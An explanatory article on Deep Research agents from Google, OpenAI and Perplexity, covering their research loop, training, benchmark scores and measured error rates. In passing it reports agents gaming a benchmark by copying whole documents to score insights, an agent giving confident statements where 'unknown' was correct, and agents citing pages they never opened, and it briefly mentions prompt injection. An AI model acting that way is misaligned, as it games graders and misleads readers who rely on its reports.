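# Deep Research agents from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity

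## What are Deep Research agents, and how do they work?

A Deep Research agent is an AI product that takes a question, plans and runs many web searches, reads the pages and writes a long report with citations. It works in the background for anywhere from a minute or two to an hour. Google launched the first product under that name in December 2024. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, followed in February 2025, and most large AI companies now offer one. Each product combines a language model, which is a program trained on very large amounts of text to write text of its own, with tools for searching the web, opening pages and doing calculations.

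Deep Research agents are most similar to search-augmented models, which are language models that answer after one or a few searches. A search-augmented model relies on what those first searches return. A Deep Research agent may run dozens of searches, or more than a hundred, and it uses the results of each round to choose the next queries. This cycle of searching, reading, identifying what is missing and searching again is the research loop.

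OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) compares Deep Research with GPT-4o, the company's general chat model at the time, by asking both for a table of twenty countries with their iPhone and Android shares, the percentage of people who want to learn another language, and the ten-year change in mobile penetration. Both answers appear in full in the Portuguese edition of the post, OpenAI's *Apresentamos a deep research* (2025). GPT-4o listed the countries, gave a few global and national figures, and wrote that language-learning percentages were not readily available. Deep Research filled in a row for every country. However, its language figure for Germany, France and Italy is 86%, which is a European average for people who think everyone should speak a foreign language, not the percentage who want to learn one. When the agent did not find the requested figure, it substituted a related one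 and labelled it.

### Three launches in ten weeks

Citron (2024) announced Google's version to subscribers of Gemini Advanced, then the paid tier of the company's assistant, in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*. When Perplexity became the third company to use the name, Willison (2025) judged that the three products did "effectively the same thing" in *Introducing Perplexity Deep Research*. The products differed in price and speed. The Decoder's *Perplexity uses Deepseek-R1 to offer Deep Research 10 times cheaper than OpenAI* compared the subscriptions, and Engadget's *Perplexity has its own ‘Deep Research’ tool now too* (2025) gave the free allowance.

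| | Google | OpenAI | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 11 December 2024 | 2 February 2025 | 14 February 2025 |
| Access | Gemini Advanced subscribers | $200 a month for 100 queries | 5 queries a day free; 500 a day for $20 a month |
| Advertised run time | a few minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Model | Gemini 1.5 Pro | an early version of o3 | probably a modified DeepSeek R1 |
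| Source | Citron | OpenAI, The Decoder | The Decoder, Engadget |

Both o3 and R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. R1 comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said it allowed Perplexity to charge 10 to 100 times less than its competitors. The lower figure matches what a subscriber who ran 100 reports a month would have paid, which was a tenth as much at Perplexity as at OpenAI. Perplexity's speed advantage is less certain. *Thoughts on Perplexity Deep Research, after 24 hours of heavy use* (uzyn, 2025), a blog post by an early user, reported that runs often took 5 to 20 minutes, possibly because of a rush of new users. That overlaps with most of OpenAI's range.

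### The research loop, step by step

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a safety document that accompanied the wider release, includes a sample question about the average rainfall in July 2023 across California, Washington and Oregon, "taken collectively". This is a small job for a Deep Research agent, but answering it can involve every step of the loop. The example run below is invented, including its rainfall figures.

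The question needs clarifying first. "Collectively" could mean the plain average of three state figures, or the average over the whole land area, in which California counts for most. If *r* is a state's rainfall and *A* its area, the average over the whole area is

(A₁r₁ + A₂r₂ + A₃r₃) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃).

A Deep Research agent can ask the user to clarify a broad query before it starts, as Camacho describes in *What's New in Advanced Deep Research*, a Perplexity help article. For example, if a user wants the average rainfall across California, Oregon and Washington, the agent can ask whether to weight it by land area. If 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 inches of rain fell in those states, the plain average is 0.23 inches. Weighted by their land areas of roughly 156,000, 96,000 and 66,000 square miles, the average is 0.19 inches.

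The agent then plans to find the official July figure for each state, find the areas, do the calculation, and compare with a second source. The three state look-ups are independent and can run in parallel, but the calculation has to wait for all of them. According to Google's product page, *Gemini Deep Research*, the company's model sorts sub-tasks this way.

Searching and reading are separate actions. The clearest description is in *DR Tulu* (2025), which presents an open agent of the same name from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute. In training, the agent has one tool that searches the web and returns snippets from the top results, another that opens a web address and returns the page's text, and a third that returns paragraphs from scientific papers. A snippet might show a rainfall figure without the month or the unit, so the agent has to open the page to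 find out what the number refers to.

The agent then finds gaps in the results. For example, the California page might give rainfall for the year to date, while the Oregon page gives only a percentage of the normal July amount. Neither number fits the formula, so the agent runs a narrower search. Google counts this process among the product's main technical difficulties. At each step, the model has to consider everything it has gathered, identify missing information and contradictions, and balance thoroughness against computation and the user's waiting time.

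Real runs are messier than this. OpenAI published part of the log for a question from GAIA, a public test of AI systems on real-world questions. The agent had to find the one 2012 conference paper in the journal *Scientific Reports* that did not mention plasmons, and name the compound it studied. Its first search led to an article on carbon nanoparticles in food caramels. A page then failed to load properly, and the agent looked for a cached copy. It found that there were four conference papers, traced them to a spring meeting of the European Materials Research Society and began to rule out the ones on plasmonics. By then it had made about twenty searches and page visits, and OpenAI hid the rest of the log to avoid revealing the answer. OpenAI explains that the notes users see during a run are summaries of the agent's reasoning, written by a second model, o3-mini.

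Once the agent has its three figures, it can write a few lines of Python to compute the weighted average. OpenAI runs this code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment without internet access, so the rainfall data has to come from pages the agent has read or files the user has supplied.

Finally, the agent writes the report and attaches citations. Google's model critiques its own draft several times, and OpenAI's can cite specific sentences or passages. In OpenAI's log for a chemistry question about how gases dissolve in glassy polymers, the agent didn't choose which numbered search results to rely on until near the end, after it had begun to arrange the sections. The model therefore generates the link between a claim and its source, and that link can be wrong even when the page exists.

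More rounds generally improve the results. On OpenAI's internal set of expert-level tasks, the pass rate rose with the maximum number of tool calls (individual uses of a search, browsing or code tool). Longer runs also need more computing power, according to OpenAI, which explains the product's cost.

### Planning, memory and the division of work

Google's agent presents its plan, and the user revises or approves it before the search starts. In the rainfall example, the user could spend a few seconds correcting a misreading of "collectively" at this stage, rather than discovering it after the agent has written a whole report.

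A run makes many model calls over several minutes, and any of them can fail. Google built a task manager that keeps a record shared by the model that plans and the models that carry out the sub-tasks. If a call fails, the run resumes from this record instead of starting over, and the user can switch off their computer while the run continues. Memory is also a problem, because a session can take in hundreds of pages. Google uses a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens, or word fragments, and a retrieval system that looks up earlier material when needed.

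Other developers divide the work among several agents. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a range of such designs. WebWeaver pairs a planner with a writer. DeepResearcher has separate browsing agents that extract relevant information from web pages, and MiroFlow arranges its agents in three tiers. FS-Researcher has two agents that keep their work in a shared set of files, so the material can exceed any one model's context window. These designs are attractive because the agent that writes the report does not have to hold every page in memory. The likely drawback is that it may work from another agent's notes, and any qualification the notes leave out will not reach the report.

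According to a MarkTechPost article reposted by gmagazine, Perplexity has moved Deep Research into Computer, a cloud system that splits a question into subtasks and sends them to more than twenty models from different developers. The model writes a program that runs thousands of retrieval steps in parallel, so it no longer has to issue queries one at a time. The program also filters the results, removes duplicates and ranks what is left.

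### Training an agent to search

OpenAI's published account of its agent is mostly about training. The company used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. OpenAI says the tasks ranged from questions with a known answer to open-ended assignments with a rubric (a list of criteria for a good response), and that a reasoning model graded both. It calls the training "end-to-end", which normally means that the score depends on the whole run rather than on each step. The company credits this training with the model's ability to plan a search, backtrack and change course when a page turns out to be useless. However, the training can reward only what the grader can recognise, so an error that no criterion covers does not lower the score.

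None of the three companies describes its agent in much more detail than this. By contrast, Ai2 has released the model weights, code, data and training environments of DR Tulu 2, which *Introducing DR Tulu 2* announced on 1 December 2026. The model is small, with 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Ai2 trained it from Qwen3.5-4B, an existing open model, using only reinforcement learning, without training it to imitate a stronger system's answers.

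Each training task needs a question and a verifier, which is a way to check the answer. In the technical report *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues automate the writing of both. They start with a collection of documents, such as company filings or scientific papers, and as few as 100 seeds, which can be names, facts or users' queries. An existing Deep Research agent explores the collection from each seed, then writes a question and a matching verifier based on what it finds. The model being trained receives only the question and has to search for the information the first agent found.

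The bottleneck is search. One attempt at a task often involves more than 100 searches, and a training run can generate roughly 10 million. Most developers of open agents send these queries to commercial search services, which charge for each query and limit how many they accept per second. Ai2 paid about $5,000 in search fees for each training run of the first DR Tulu. Past a certain point, adding processors does not speed up training, because they sit idle waiting for search results.

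Chen and colleagues replaced the live web with a simulated search environment. They predicted the queries an agent would be likely to make for each question, fetched the matching web pages once, and stored them locally for the model to search during training. The average search wait per attempt fell from 186 seconds to 0.8, and search fees fell from $4,548 to $17.52. The lower fees also made longer attempts affordable. Earlier open agents trained with context windows of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, some with as few as 10 tool calls per attempt, while DR Tulu 2 trained with 128,000 tokens and up to 150 calls.

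A model trained in simulation might learn the simulation's quirks and then do badly on the real web. Chen and colleagues tested for this by running the models on live search after training. Average accuracy was 27.5% for the untrained model, 35.4% after training on the live web and 38.2% after training in simulation. The simulation seems to have done no harm, but a lead of under three points is weak evidence that it works better than the live web. Earlier work had found a loss from training in simulation, and the choice of pages appears to explain at least part of the difference. With the same questions, a store that included the specially fetched pages gave better results than a fixed collection such as Wikipedia. Training with a weaker search engine also gave better results than training with a strong one, because the model learned to keep searching for longer.

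A separate experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) supports this. An agent trained on simulated search scored 50.3% on WideSearch, a test of collecting many items from the web, while one trained with a live search engine scored 45.6%. Both agents learned to search less, going from about 5 queries per attempt to 3.5. The agent trained in simulation went from 2.5 page readings per attempt to 4, because the designers had deliberately kept detail out of the search snippets. The agent trained on live search dropped to 1.5, because real snippets often contained enough to answer. This matters for products that promise citations, because an agent that answers from snippets may cite pages it has never opened.

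Long reports are also hard to grade because they have no single correct answer. Most open agents train on short questions with easily verified answers, and *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research*, a paper on the first DR Tulu, argues that this training does not carry over to realistic long-form work. Its solution is to revise the grading rubrics during training, adding criteria based on facts found in the searches and on differences between the model's competing answers, so that the grading keeps pace as the model improves.

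It is hard to judge how much of this applies to the commercial agents. Google owns a search engine, so it presumably does not face the same outside fees and limits. But any company that trains an agent this way has to supply tasks, a way to grade the agent's work and a very large number of searches.

### Versions since launch

The systems have changed while keeping the same names. In April 2025 OpenAI added a lighter version, which ran on a variant of its smaller o4-mini model, and raised the monthly allowance to 250 queries on the $200 plan, 25 on the cheaper Plus plan and 5 for free users. According to OpenAI's updates, ChatGPT switched subscribers to the lighter version automatically once they reached the limit for the full one. Test results from that period labelled only "ChatGPT Deep Research" may therefore mix two models. An update on 10 February 2026 let users restrict the search to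 websites they trust, follow a run in real time and interrupt it with corrections or new sources.

Google moved Deep Research from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the product's first reasoning model, and later to Gemini 3, which was still listed on the product page at the end of November 2026. For developers, Google's *Deep Research preview* lists an April 2026 release with two versions, a faster one called Deep Research that is cheaper to run and a more exhaustive one called Deep Research Max.

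Çıtak (2026), in *Perplexity upgrades Deep Research tool with Claude Opus 4.5 integration*, reported in February 2026 that Perplexity had switched Deep Research to a model from another supplier, the American company Anthropic, alongside Perplexity's own search engine and code sandbox. Camacho later listed the newer Opus 4.6 for subscribers to Max, the top plan, while Opus 4.5 was gradually reaching the cheaper Pro plan. Perplexity kept Opus 4.6 as the central reasoning model when it moved Deep Research into Computer.

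All three products can also use sources beyond the public web. OpenAI's agent could read uploaded files from the start, and since February 2026 it can connect to outside apps and to any data source that supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to other software. Google's can search a user's Gmail, Drive and Chat with the user's permission, and Perplexity's reads uploaded documents and spreadsheets alongside web pages. A company can therefore combine public sources with its own strategy memos in a report on a competitor. Prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text planted in a web page for an instruction, becomes a more serious risk when the same run also handles confidential material.

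Deep Research agents have become harder to distinguish from the rest of a chat product. Since July 2025, ChatGPT users have been able to run Deep Research with a visual browser through agent mode, a general setting for tasks that take many steps. Perplexity's agent is now part of a system that also produces slide decks and live spreadsheets. Access to search, web pages and code is therefore no longer enough to identify a Deep Research agent. The number of rounds of searching and reading the system completes before it answers is a more useful distinction, though it varies with the product, the subscription and the date.

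## What do the benchmark scores show?

Companies usually announce a Deep Research agent with scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. Some benchmarks consist of short questions with one checkable answer. Others require a long report, which a person or a model grades against a rubric. Short answers are easy to grade with little room for dispute, but they show only whether the agent found the answer. For the rainfall question in OpenAI's system card, a grader would check only the final figure, not the rest of the response, including its citations. A rubric can cover the rest of the report, but the score then depends on who wrote the criteria and how the grader applied them.

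### Short-answer scores since 2025

Most of the companies' published scores come from four tests. Humanity's Last Exam has more than 3,000 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects, from classics to rocket science. BrowseComp, from OpenAI, asks for facts that are hard to find on the web but easy to check. SimpleQA, also from OpenAI, consists of short factual questions. Google's DeepSearchQA has 900 tasks in which each step depends on the one before. For each task, the agent has to return a complete set of answers, so missing and wrong items both count against it.

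| Agent | Humanity's Last Exam | BrowseComp | SimpleQA | DeepSearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2025 | 26.6% | 51.5% | – | – |
| Perplexity, February 2025 | 21.1% | – | 93.9% | – |
| Google, December 2025 | 46.4% | 59.2% | – | 66.1% |
| Google Deep Research Max, April 2026 | 54.6% | 85.9% | – | 93.3% |

Perplexity first reported a score of 20.5% on Humanity's Last Exam. *Build with Gemini Deep Research* (Haas and Basu Mallick, 2025) gives the December figures. *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) gives the April results only as a chart, and the last row shows the values as reported.

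In four months, Google's agent gained about 27 points on each of the two tests that mainly measure search, and 8 on Humanity's Last Exam, where finding the right page is often only part of the problem. Google's strongest agent was still far from saturating the exam in April 2026, although Frank Downing of the investment firm ARK Invest had predicted in February 2025 that it could be "saturated within the next 12 months" (Fortune, 2025). Scores on DeepSearchQA were already so high by April 2026 that the test left little room to distinguish good agents from better ones. Newer models have probably raised all of these scores since.

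### What the companies compared

OpenAI's Deep Research scored 26.6%, the highest on a list that included OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1 (9.1%) and DeepSeek R1 (9.4%). Deep Research could browse the web and run Python, but o1 and R1 answered without tools, according to *Agents Go Deep*, a news item on the launch. Deep Research also ran on a newer model, o3. The 17-point gap therefore combines the effects of a better model, web access and Python. OpenAI did not publish a score for the same model without tools, which would have helped separate these effects. R1 and o3-mini answered only the text questions because they cannot read images.

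The choice of exam questions also makes any model released afterwards look better than it should compared with earlier ones. *We're in Deep Research*, a commentary on the launch, quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who noted that the exam's makers had picked questions that the leading models of the time got wrong.

Perplexity's 93.9% on SimpleQA should not be compared with the scores of models working from memory. OpenAI built the test to measure what a model remembers from training and whether it makes things up when it does not know the answer. When a system has a search engine, the same questions mostly measure whether it can look up a fact. That skill is useful, but it is the least one would expect of a product that searches for several minutes.

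Google's April chart reportedly compared Deep Research Max with a general OpenAI model, and left out both OpenAI's Deep Research product and its strongest search model. It isn't clear which of those two would have scored higher. According to FutureSearch's *OpenAI Deep Research* (2025), OpenAI's agent did worse than a later release of ordinary ChatGPT, which used o3 with search. A fair comparison would have included each company's best system for the task, whatever its name.

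On GAIA, a test of real-world questions, OpenAI's agent averaged 67.4% with one attempt per question, against 63.6% for the previous leader. It scored 72.6% by taking the consensus of 64 attempts at each question, but people using the product normally run a question once. *Agents Go Deep* adds that a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, spent 24 hours on an imitation that ran a general model in a research loop. Without any special training, it scored 55.2% on GAIA, about four-fifths of OpenAI's single-attempt score.

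GAIA also has the clearest case of leaked answers. OpenAI found that GAIA's answers had spread widely online, so it blocked several websites during the test. Otherwise, an agent with web access could search for a question's wording, find a copy of the answers and answer correctly without doing the research. Blocking helps only with the copies a tester knows about. Any public test that agents take with live web search carries the same risk, which grows as more people post and discuss the questions.

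### OpenAI's test on expert tasks

OpenAI also ran a private test closer to what customers want, giving the agent expert-level tasks from several fields. Domain experts judged that the agent had automated hours of difficult manual work. On the question about gases in glassy polymers, OpenAI estimated that the agent saved four hours.

The pass rates were still low. OpenAI charted them by the tasks' estimated economic value, from low to very high, and by the hours a person would need, from 1–3 to 10 or more. Both charts stop at 25%, so the agent failed at least three in four tasks in every group. *OpenAI launches "Deep Research," an agent to automate complex online research tasks* (Buntz, 2025) reports a best result of nearly 20%, with weaker results on more valuable tasks. Buntz called the easier group "low-complexity", although OpenAI's chart sorts by value.

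OpenAI observed that a task's value predicted the pass rate better than the hours it would take a person, and concluded that different things are difficult for models and for people. A ten-hour job may involve a lot of reading, which an agent does quickly, while a valuable task may depend on judgement or hard-to-find information. If this holds more widely, the time a task takes is a poor guide to whether to give it to an agent.

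If only the 20% of reports that pass save four hours each, the average saving is 48 minutes per report, minus the time spent working out which reports passed. This probably underestimates the saving, since a failed report can still contain useful sources. It is hard to say more because OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks or a pass rate for human experts. The test is also from February 2025, and the product has changed models since.

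### How DeepResearch Bench grades a report

DeepResearch Bench is the most widely used test of whole reports. To choose its topics, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) started with 96,147 queries that people had sent to a chatbot with web search. A model picked out the 44,019 that called for deep research and sorted them into 22 subjects. Experts then wrote 100 tasks with the same mix of subjects, half in English and half in Chinese.

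A second model, the judge, grades the reports. For each task it decides how much weight to give to comprehensiveness, depth, following instructions and readability, and writes detailed criteria under each. It then scores two reports side by side, the agent's and a reference report on the same task. If *S* is a report's weighted total, the final score is

S(agent) / (S(agent) + S(reference)).

A report as good as the reference scores 50 and one half as good scores 33, so gaps between scores understate differences in quality. In the 2025 results, Google's agent scored 48.9, OpenAI's 47.0 and Perplexity's 42.3. Under the scoring formula, these correspond to roughly 96%, 89% and 73% of the reference's quality.

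Du and colleagues used reference reports that Google's Gemini Deep Research had written in April 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Google's agent was in effect compared with its own earlier reports, so a score near 50 would be expected. OpenAI's agent was judged against another company's standard for a good report. The ranking may still be right, but a two-point lead is too small to rule out the possibility that this setup favoured Google's agent.

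Scores on the leaderboard also change over time. By December 2025 it showed 49.7 for Google's agent and 46.5 for OpenAI's, as quoted in *A Hierarchical Tree-based approach for creating Configurable and Static Deep Research Agent* (2025). The gap had grown from 1.9 points to 3.3 under the same product names. The paper's own agent scored only 34.7, although it runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind Google's product at the time. How developers build and train the research loop therefore seems to matter a good deal on this test.

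### Different rubrics, different rankings

DeepResearch Bench II scores a report by how many separate criteria it meets, whereas the original DeepResearch Bench compares it with a report from Gemini. The newer test has 132 tasks and 9,430 criteria, about 71 per task, covering recall of information, analysis and presentation, according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026). Experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing the criteria. Scores on the two tests cannot be compared, because a 50 on DeepResearch Bench II would mean that a report met half the criteria, while a 50 on the original means that it equalled Gemini's.

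In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measure only how much relevant knowledge a report covers. They build a tree of linked Wikipedia articles around a topic, in which a chain of links might run from the television producer Lew Grade to his company and then to one of its programmes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 selects ten branches, writes a research question about their broader themes, and writes a criterion for every link in those branches, an average of 306 per task. The agent being tested sees only the question.

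Breadth gives each branch equal weight. Depth gives more weight to the branches that a report develops furthest, and a missing link reduces the credit for everything beyond it. Overall coverage is √(breadth × depth), so a report with 80% breadth and 20% depth gets 40%, not 50%. These are some of the results for 16 systems:

| | Breadth | Depth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with web search | 53.09% | 61.91% | 57.04% |
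| Grok 4.5 with web search | 49.06% | 53.69% | 50.98% |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 45.77% | 54.32% | 49.45% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 40.00% | 54.08% | 46.06% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with web search | 42.65% | 49.44% | 45.50% |

Perplexity's agent came third on depth and eleventh on breadth, although the same judge scored the same reports for both. On other benchmarks, it trailed Google's and OpenAI's agents in DeepResearch Bench but came first in *DRACO* (2026), which also grades accuracy and citations. General models with built-in search, from Anthropic and xAI, took the top two places in the table, ahead of every dedicated Deep Research product tested. However, OpenAI's entry ran on a much older model and Google's Deep Research agent did not take part, so the result is weak evidence about whether dedicated agents still have an advantage.

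Scores also depend on which model writes the test. Claude had written the questions and criteria and then came first, so Huang and colleagues rebuilt ten tasks with Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Opus 5 stayed ahead of the three rivals they retested, but its average fell from 56.8% to 40.2%, and its lead over Grok shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten tasks are too few to measure the bias precisely, but a drop of more than 16 points on corresponding topics is harder to dismiss. A coverage score of 57% therefore cannot mean that a report contains 57% of what a reader needs.

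### Can a model grade the reports?

Nearly all of these benchmarks use a model to grade reports, because experts take hours to grade long ones. Model judges have known weaknesses. Du and colleagues found that a judge grading one report at a time tends to score everything high, so they added the reference report. Swapping the order of the two reports slightly lowered the judge's agreement with experts, from 71.3% to 69.6%.

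To check the judge, Du and colleagues had three experts per task score reports from four agents on the 50 Chinese tasks. The judge picked the same winner as the experts in 71.3% of pairs, and the experts agreed with one another in 68.4%. The judge was thus about as reliable as another expert, though chance alone would give 50%. Du and colleagues also report a correlation of 99.5% between the judge's average scores and the experts', but this rests on only four agents, and a judge with a plain prompt and no criteria reached 98.9%. The check did not cover the English tasks.

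Model judges agree more closely with people when the questions are narrower. For DRBench Pro, people reviewed 3,695 verdicts on whether a report covered a given link. Gemini 2.5 Pro's macro-F1 against the human reviews was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement (macro-F1 balances missed items against false ones). When the judge could also answer "partially satisfied", the figure fell to 0.81, and for another judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, it fell from 0.87 to 0.63. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which has more than 2,500 criteria written by experts, compared three model judges with nine human annotators and also found better agreement without partial credit. *DEER* (2025) instead gave the judge guidance from experts.

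Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can give a poor report a high score. *DRBench* (2025), which tests research on company documents and is unrelated to DRBench Pro, counts how many known insights a report contains. In early trials, several agents found nearly all of them by copying out entire documents. *DRBench* then capped submissions at five more insights than the answer key contains. Without such a cap, a rubric that counts content will favour long reports, though a reader may prefer a short one.

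A report's reasoning is harder to grade than its coverage. *RubricAtlas* (2026) takes its criteria from the analyses that recur in expert reports and checks which of them an agent's report completes. It also tested general rules for judging whether an argument is valid, but left them out of the combined score because they needed more validation. A report can therefore score well by including every analysis an expert would expect, even if its conclusion does not follow from them.

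## How often are the reports and their citations wrong?

A Deep Research report can go wrong in at least four ways. It may cite a web address that does not exist, or a real page that does not support the claim. The claim may be false. The report may also leave out evidence that a reader needs to judge the claim. A check for one of these failures can easily miss the others.

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of investment research, includes two claims that a program would misjudge if it checked only whether links load. One report valued the software company Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion, which other sources confirm, but the cited address did not load and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, had no copy of it. The other claim, that the UK's competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, was false. The agent cited the regulator's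 real page on the case, which gives the date as 3 November.

Missing evidence is harder to detect, because every sentence in the report may be accurate. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) grades omissions from 1 to 5 by how much the claim would have to change. A score of 1 means the missing details do not affect the main point, 3 means a missing condition makes the claim too broad or too certain, and 5 means the claim needs replacing. A claim can score 5 without contradicting its source. For example, a report might correctly cite a trial in which a drug reduced deaths, but leave out two larger trials that found no effect.

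### Addresses that do not exist

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that two Deep Research agents and eight search-augmented models cited in their answers to the DeepResearch Bench tasks. The answers, collected by Du and colleagues in 2025, contained about 23,000 addresses.

A program requested each address, presenting itself as an ordinary browser. It counted an address as non-resolving if the server did not respond or returned an error other than 403, which websites often use to block automated visitors. The program then looked up each non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine. If the archive had a copy, the page had once existed, and the address was counted as a stale URL. Otherwise, the page had probably never existed, and the address was counted as a hallucinated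 URL.

| | Addresses per answer | Non-resolving | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 41.2 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 113.1 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16.1 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| All eight search-augmented models | 3.0 to 24.3 | 6.8% | 4.8% | 2.0% |

OpenAI's reports contain an average of 41.2 URLs, of which 3.5%, or about 1.4, are hallucinated. Gemini's contain an average of 113.1, of which 13.3%, or about 15, are hallucinated. The average OpenAI report has about four dead links, and the average Gemini report has about 21.

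Together, the two agents hallucinated 10.7% of their web addresses, more than twice the rate of the search-augmented models. But nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses came from Gemini, and OpenAI's rate was below the search-augmented average, so the results do not show that Deep Research agents in general hallucinate more addresses. The two systems built on Gemini 2.5 Pro make a better comparison. Their rates were 4.8% with ordinary search and 13.3% with Deep Research. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent working through many pages may blend parts of real addresses into a plausible new one, and that OpenAI may allow its agent to cite only pages it has visited. They could not check either idea without access to the companies' systems.

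Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates lower bounds, but the method can err in both directions. The Wayback Machine has not saved every page, so a real page that it missed counts as hallucinated once it goes offline. Connection failures also count as non-resolving, but when Rao and colleagues opened 65 such addresses from a second dataset in a full browser, just over half belonged to working sites. Some stale pages may also have been online when the agent cited them. In the other direction, some websites return an ordinary page even for an invented address, and the program would count that address as working. Since both agents went through the same procedure, the large gap between them is more reliable than either rate.

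The second dataset had 168,021 URLs from three search-augmented models answering experts' questions in 32 fields. The share that did not load ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, it reached 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. The dataset included no Deep Research agents, so it is unclear whether their rates vary as much by subject.

### Pages that do not support the claim

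DeepResearch Bench also tests whether each cited page supports the claim attached to it. The model Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs each claim in a report with its cited URL and removes duplicates. Another program fetches each page, and the model decides, yes or no, whether the text contains enough evidence for the claim.

In the 2025 results, the cited page supported 90.2% of Perplexity's cited claims, 81.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 78.0% of OpenAI's. Du and colleagues counted an average of 31 supported citations per task for Perplexity, 111 for Gemini and 41 for OpenAI. Combined with the percentages, these counts imply roughly 3, 25 and 12 unsupported citations per task, so Gemini supplied the most supported citations and also the most unsupported ones. Rao and colleagues expect the test's scores to be too high when some addresses are hallucinated, because it assumes the cited pages can be retrieved.

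The results also depend heavily on the wording of the tasks. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, had experts add instructions on length, scope and format to the same 100 tasks, then repeated the citation test. The share of citations that were supported fell to 66.0% for OpenAI's o3 agent, 57.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.3% for Perplexity. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the more demanding prompts. That may explain part of the fall for OpenAI and Google, but Perplexity's figure looks like a measurement problem. Its agent is also listed as having 29 supported citations per task, which at 5.3% would require about 550 citations per report.

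### False claims and claims nobody could confirm

A citation test does not cover claims without a citation, and a cited page can itself be wrong. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore checked claims against the wider web. It tested nine products on 100 tasks, with the OpenAI, Google and Perplexity reports collected in August and September 2025. A checking agent built on GPT-5 mini extracted statements about things like numbers, dates, events and people, and searched for evidence on each. The agent marked a statement right if the evidence supported it, wrong if the evidence contradicted it, and unknown if there was too little evidence.

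| Average per report | Statements | Right | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 45.98 | 35.04 | 2.72 | 8.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.99 | 66.65 | 4.16 | 16.18 |
| Perplexity | 61.34 | 36.16 | 9.08 | 16.10 |

OpenAI's score was 76.2%, with about 6% of its claims wrong and another 18% that could not be confirmed. Gemini's shares were similar, at 5% and 19%, while Perplexity's were 15% and 26%. An unconfirmed claim may be true but obscure, or it may be invented. A reader who has to rely on the report will probably spend more time on the unconfirmed claims than on the wrong ones, because there are more of them and no contrary source to settle the matter.

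The checker also makes mistakes. Four experts labelled 80 of its statements, and their verdicts matched the checker's in 73% of cases when "wrong" and "unknown" were counted as one category. Wang and colleagues had a human expert, assisted by GPT-5.2, review 20 of the disagreements, and the expert sided with the checker in 70% of them. The checker may therefore be more accurate than the 73% suggests, although a reviewer using one OpenAI model may be inclined to agree with another. Human verdicts are also unreliable. In *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level specialists working without assistance correctly judged only 60.8% of a set of claims from Deep Research reports for which the researchers already knew the right labels.

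OpenAI warned in its February 2025 launch post that Deep Research could struggle to distinguish authoritative information from rumours and often failed to convey uncertainty accurately. The system card, published the same month, reports that the agent was 86% accurate and hallucinated 13% of the time on a test of facts about people. OpenAI also found that it tended not to answer "unknown" when that was the correct answer. In a report, this tendency would lead the agent to fill a gap with a confident statement instead of telling the reader it had found nothing.

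### Facts missing from the report

*DRACO* grades reports against the facts that experts think an answer should contain. Perplexity staff wrote it with Jeremy Yang, a professor at Harvard Business School, according to the HBS AI Institute. They selected requests made to Perplexity's own Deep Research agent in September and October 2025 where the user later showed dissatisfaction. A model removed personal details and made the requests more specific. Experts then wrote an average of 39 criteria for each of the final 100 tasks. About half the criteria are facts that the report must state correctly.

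Perplexity's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 67.9% on factual accuracy. Google's December 2025 version scored 54.9%, and OpenAI's o3 version from June 2025 scored 51.4%. A report gets no points for a fact it omits or gets wrong, so OpenAI's score means that its reports contained about half of the expected facts, weighted by importance. The score is a poor measure of how many of its claims were false. Scores for citation quality were lower, at 64.6%, 51.5% and 45.8% respectively, but they also depend mostly on whether a report cites the primary documents that the experts wanted.

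Presentation scores were much higher, at 90.3% for Perplexity and 87.1% for Google. A Google report could therefore look almost complete while omitting or misstating nearly half of what the experts expected.

Perplexity's role in the test could have helped or hurt its score. Its staff chose requests that had disappointed Perplexity's users, and they revised any rubric on which its agent scored above 90%. Both choices made the test harder for Perplexity especially. But the staff also selected the judge and rewrote the requests to include the kinds of detail that had produced good results on Perplexity. The 13-point lead on factual accuracy needs to be confirmed by a test that none of the competitors designed.

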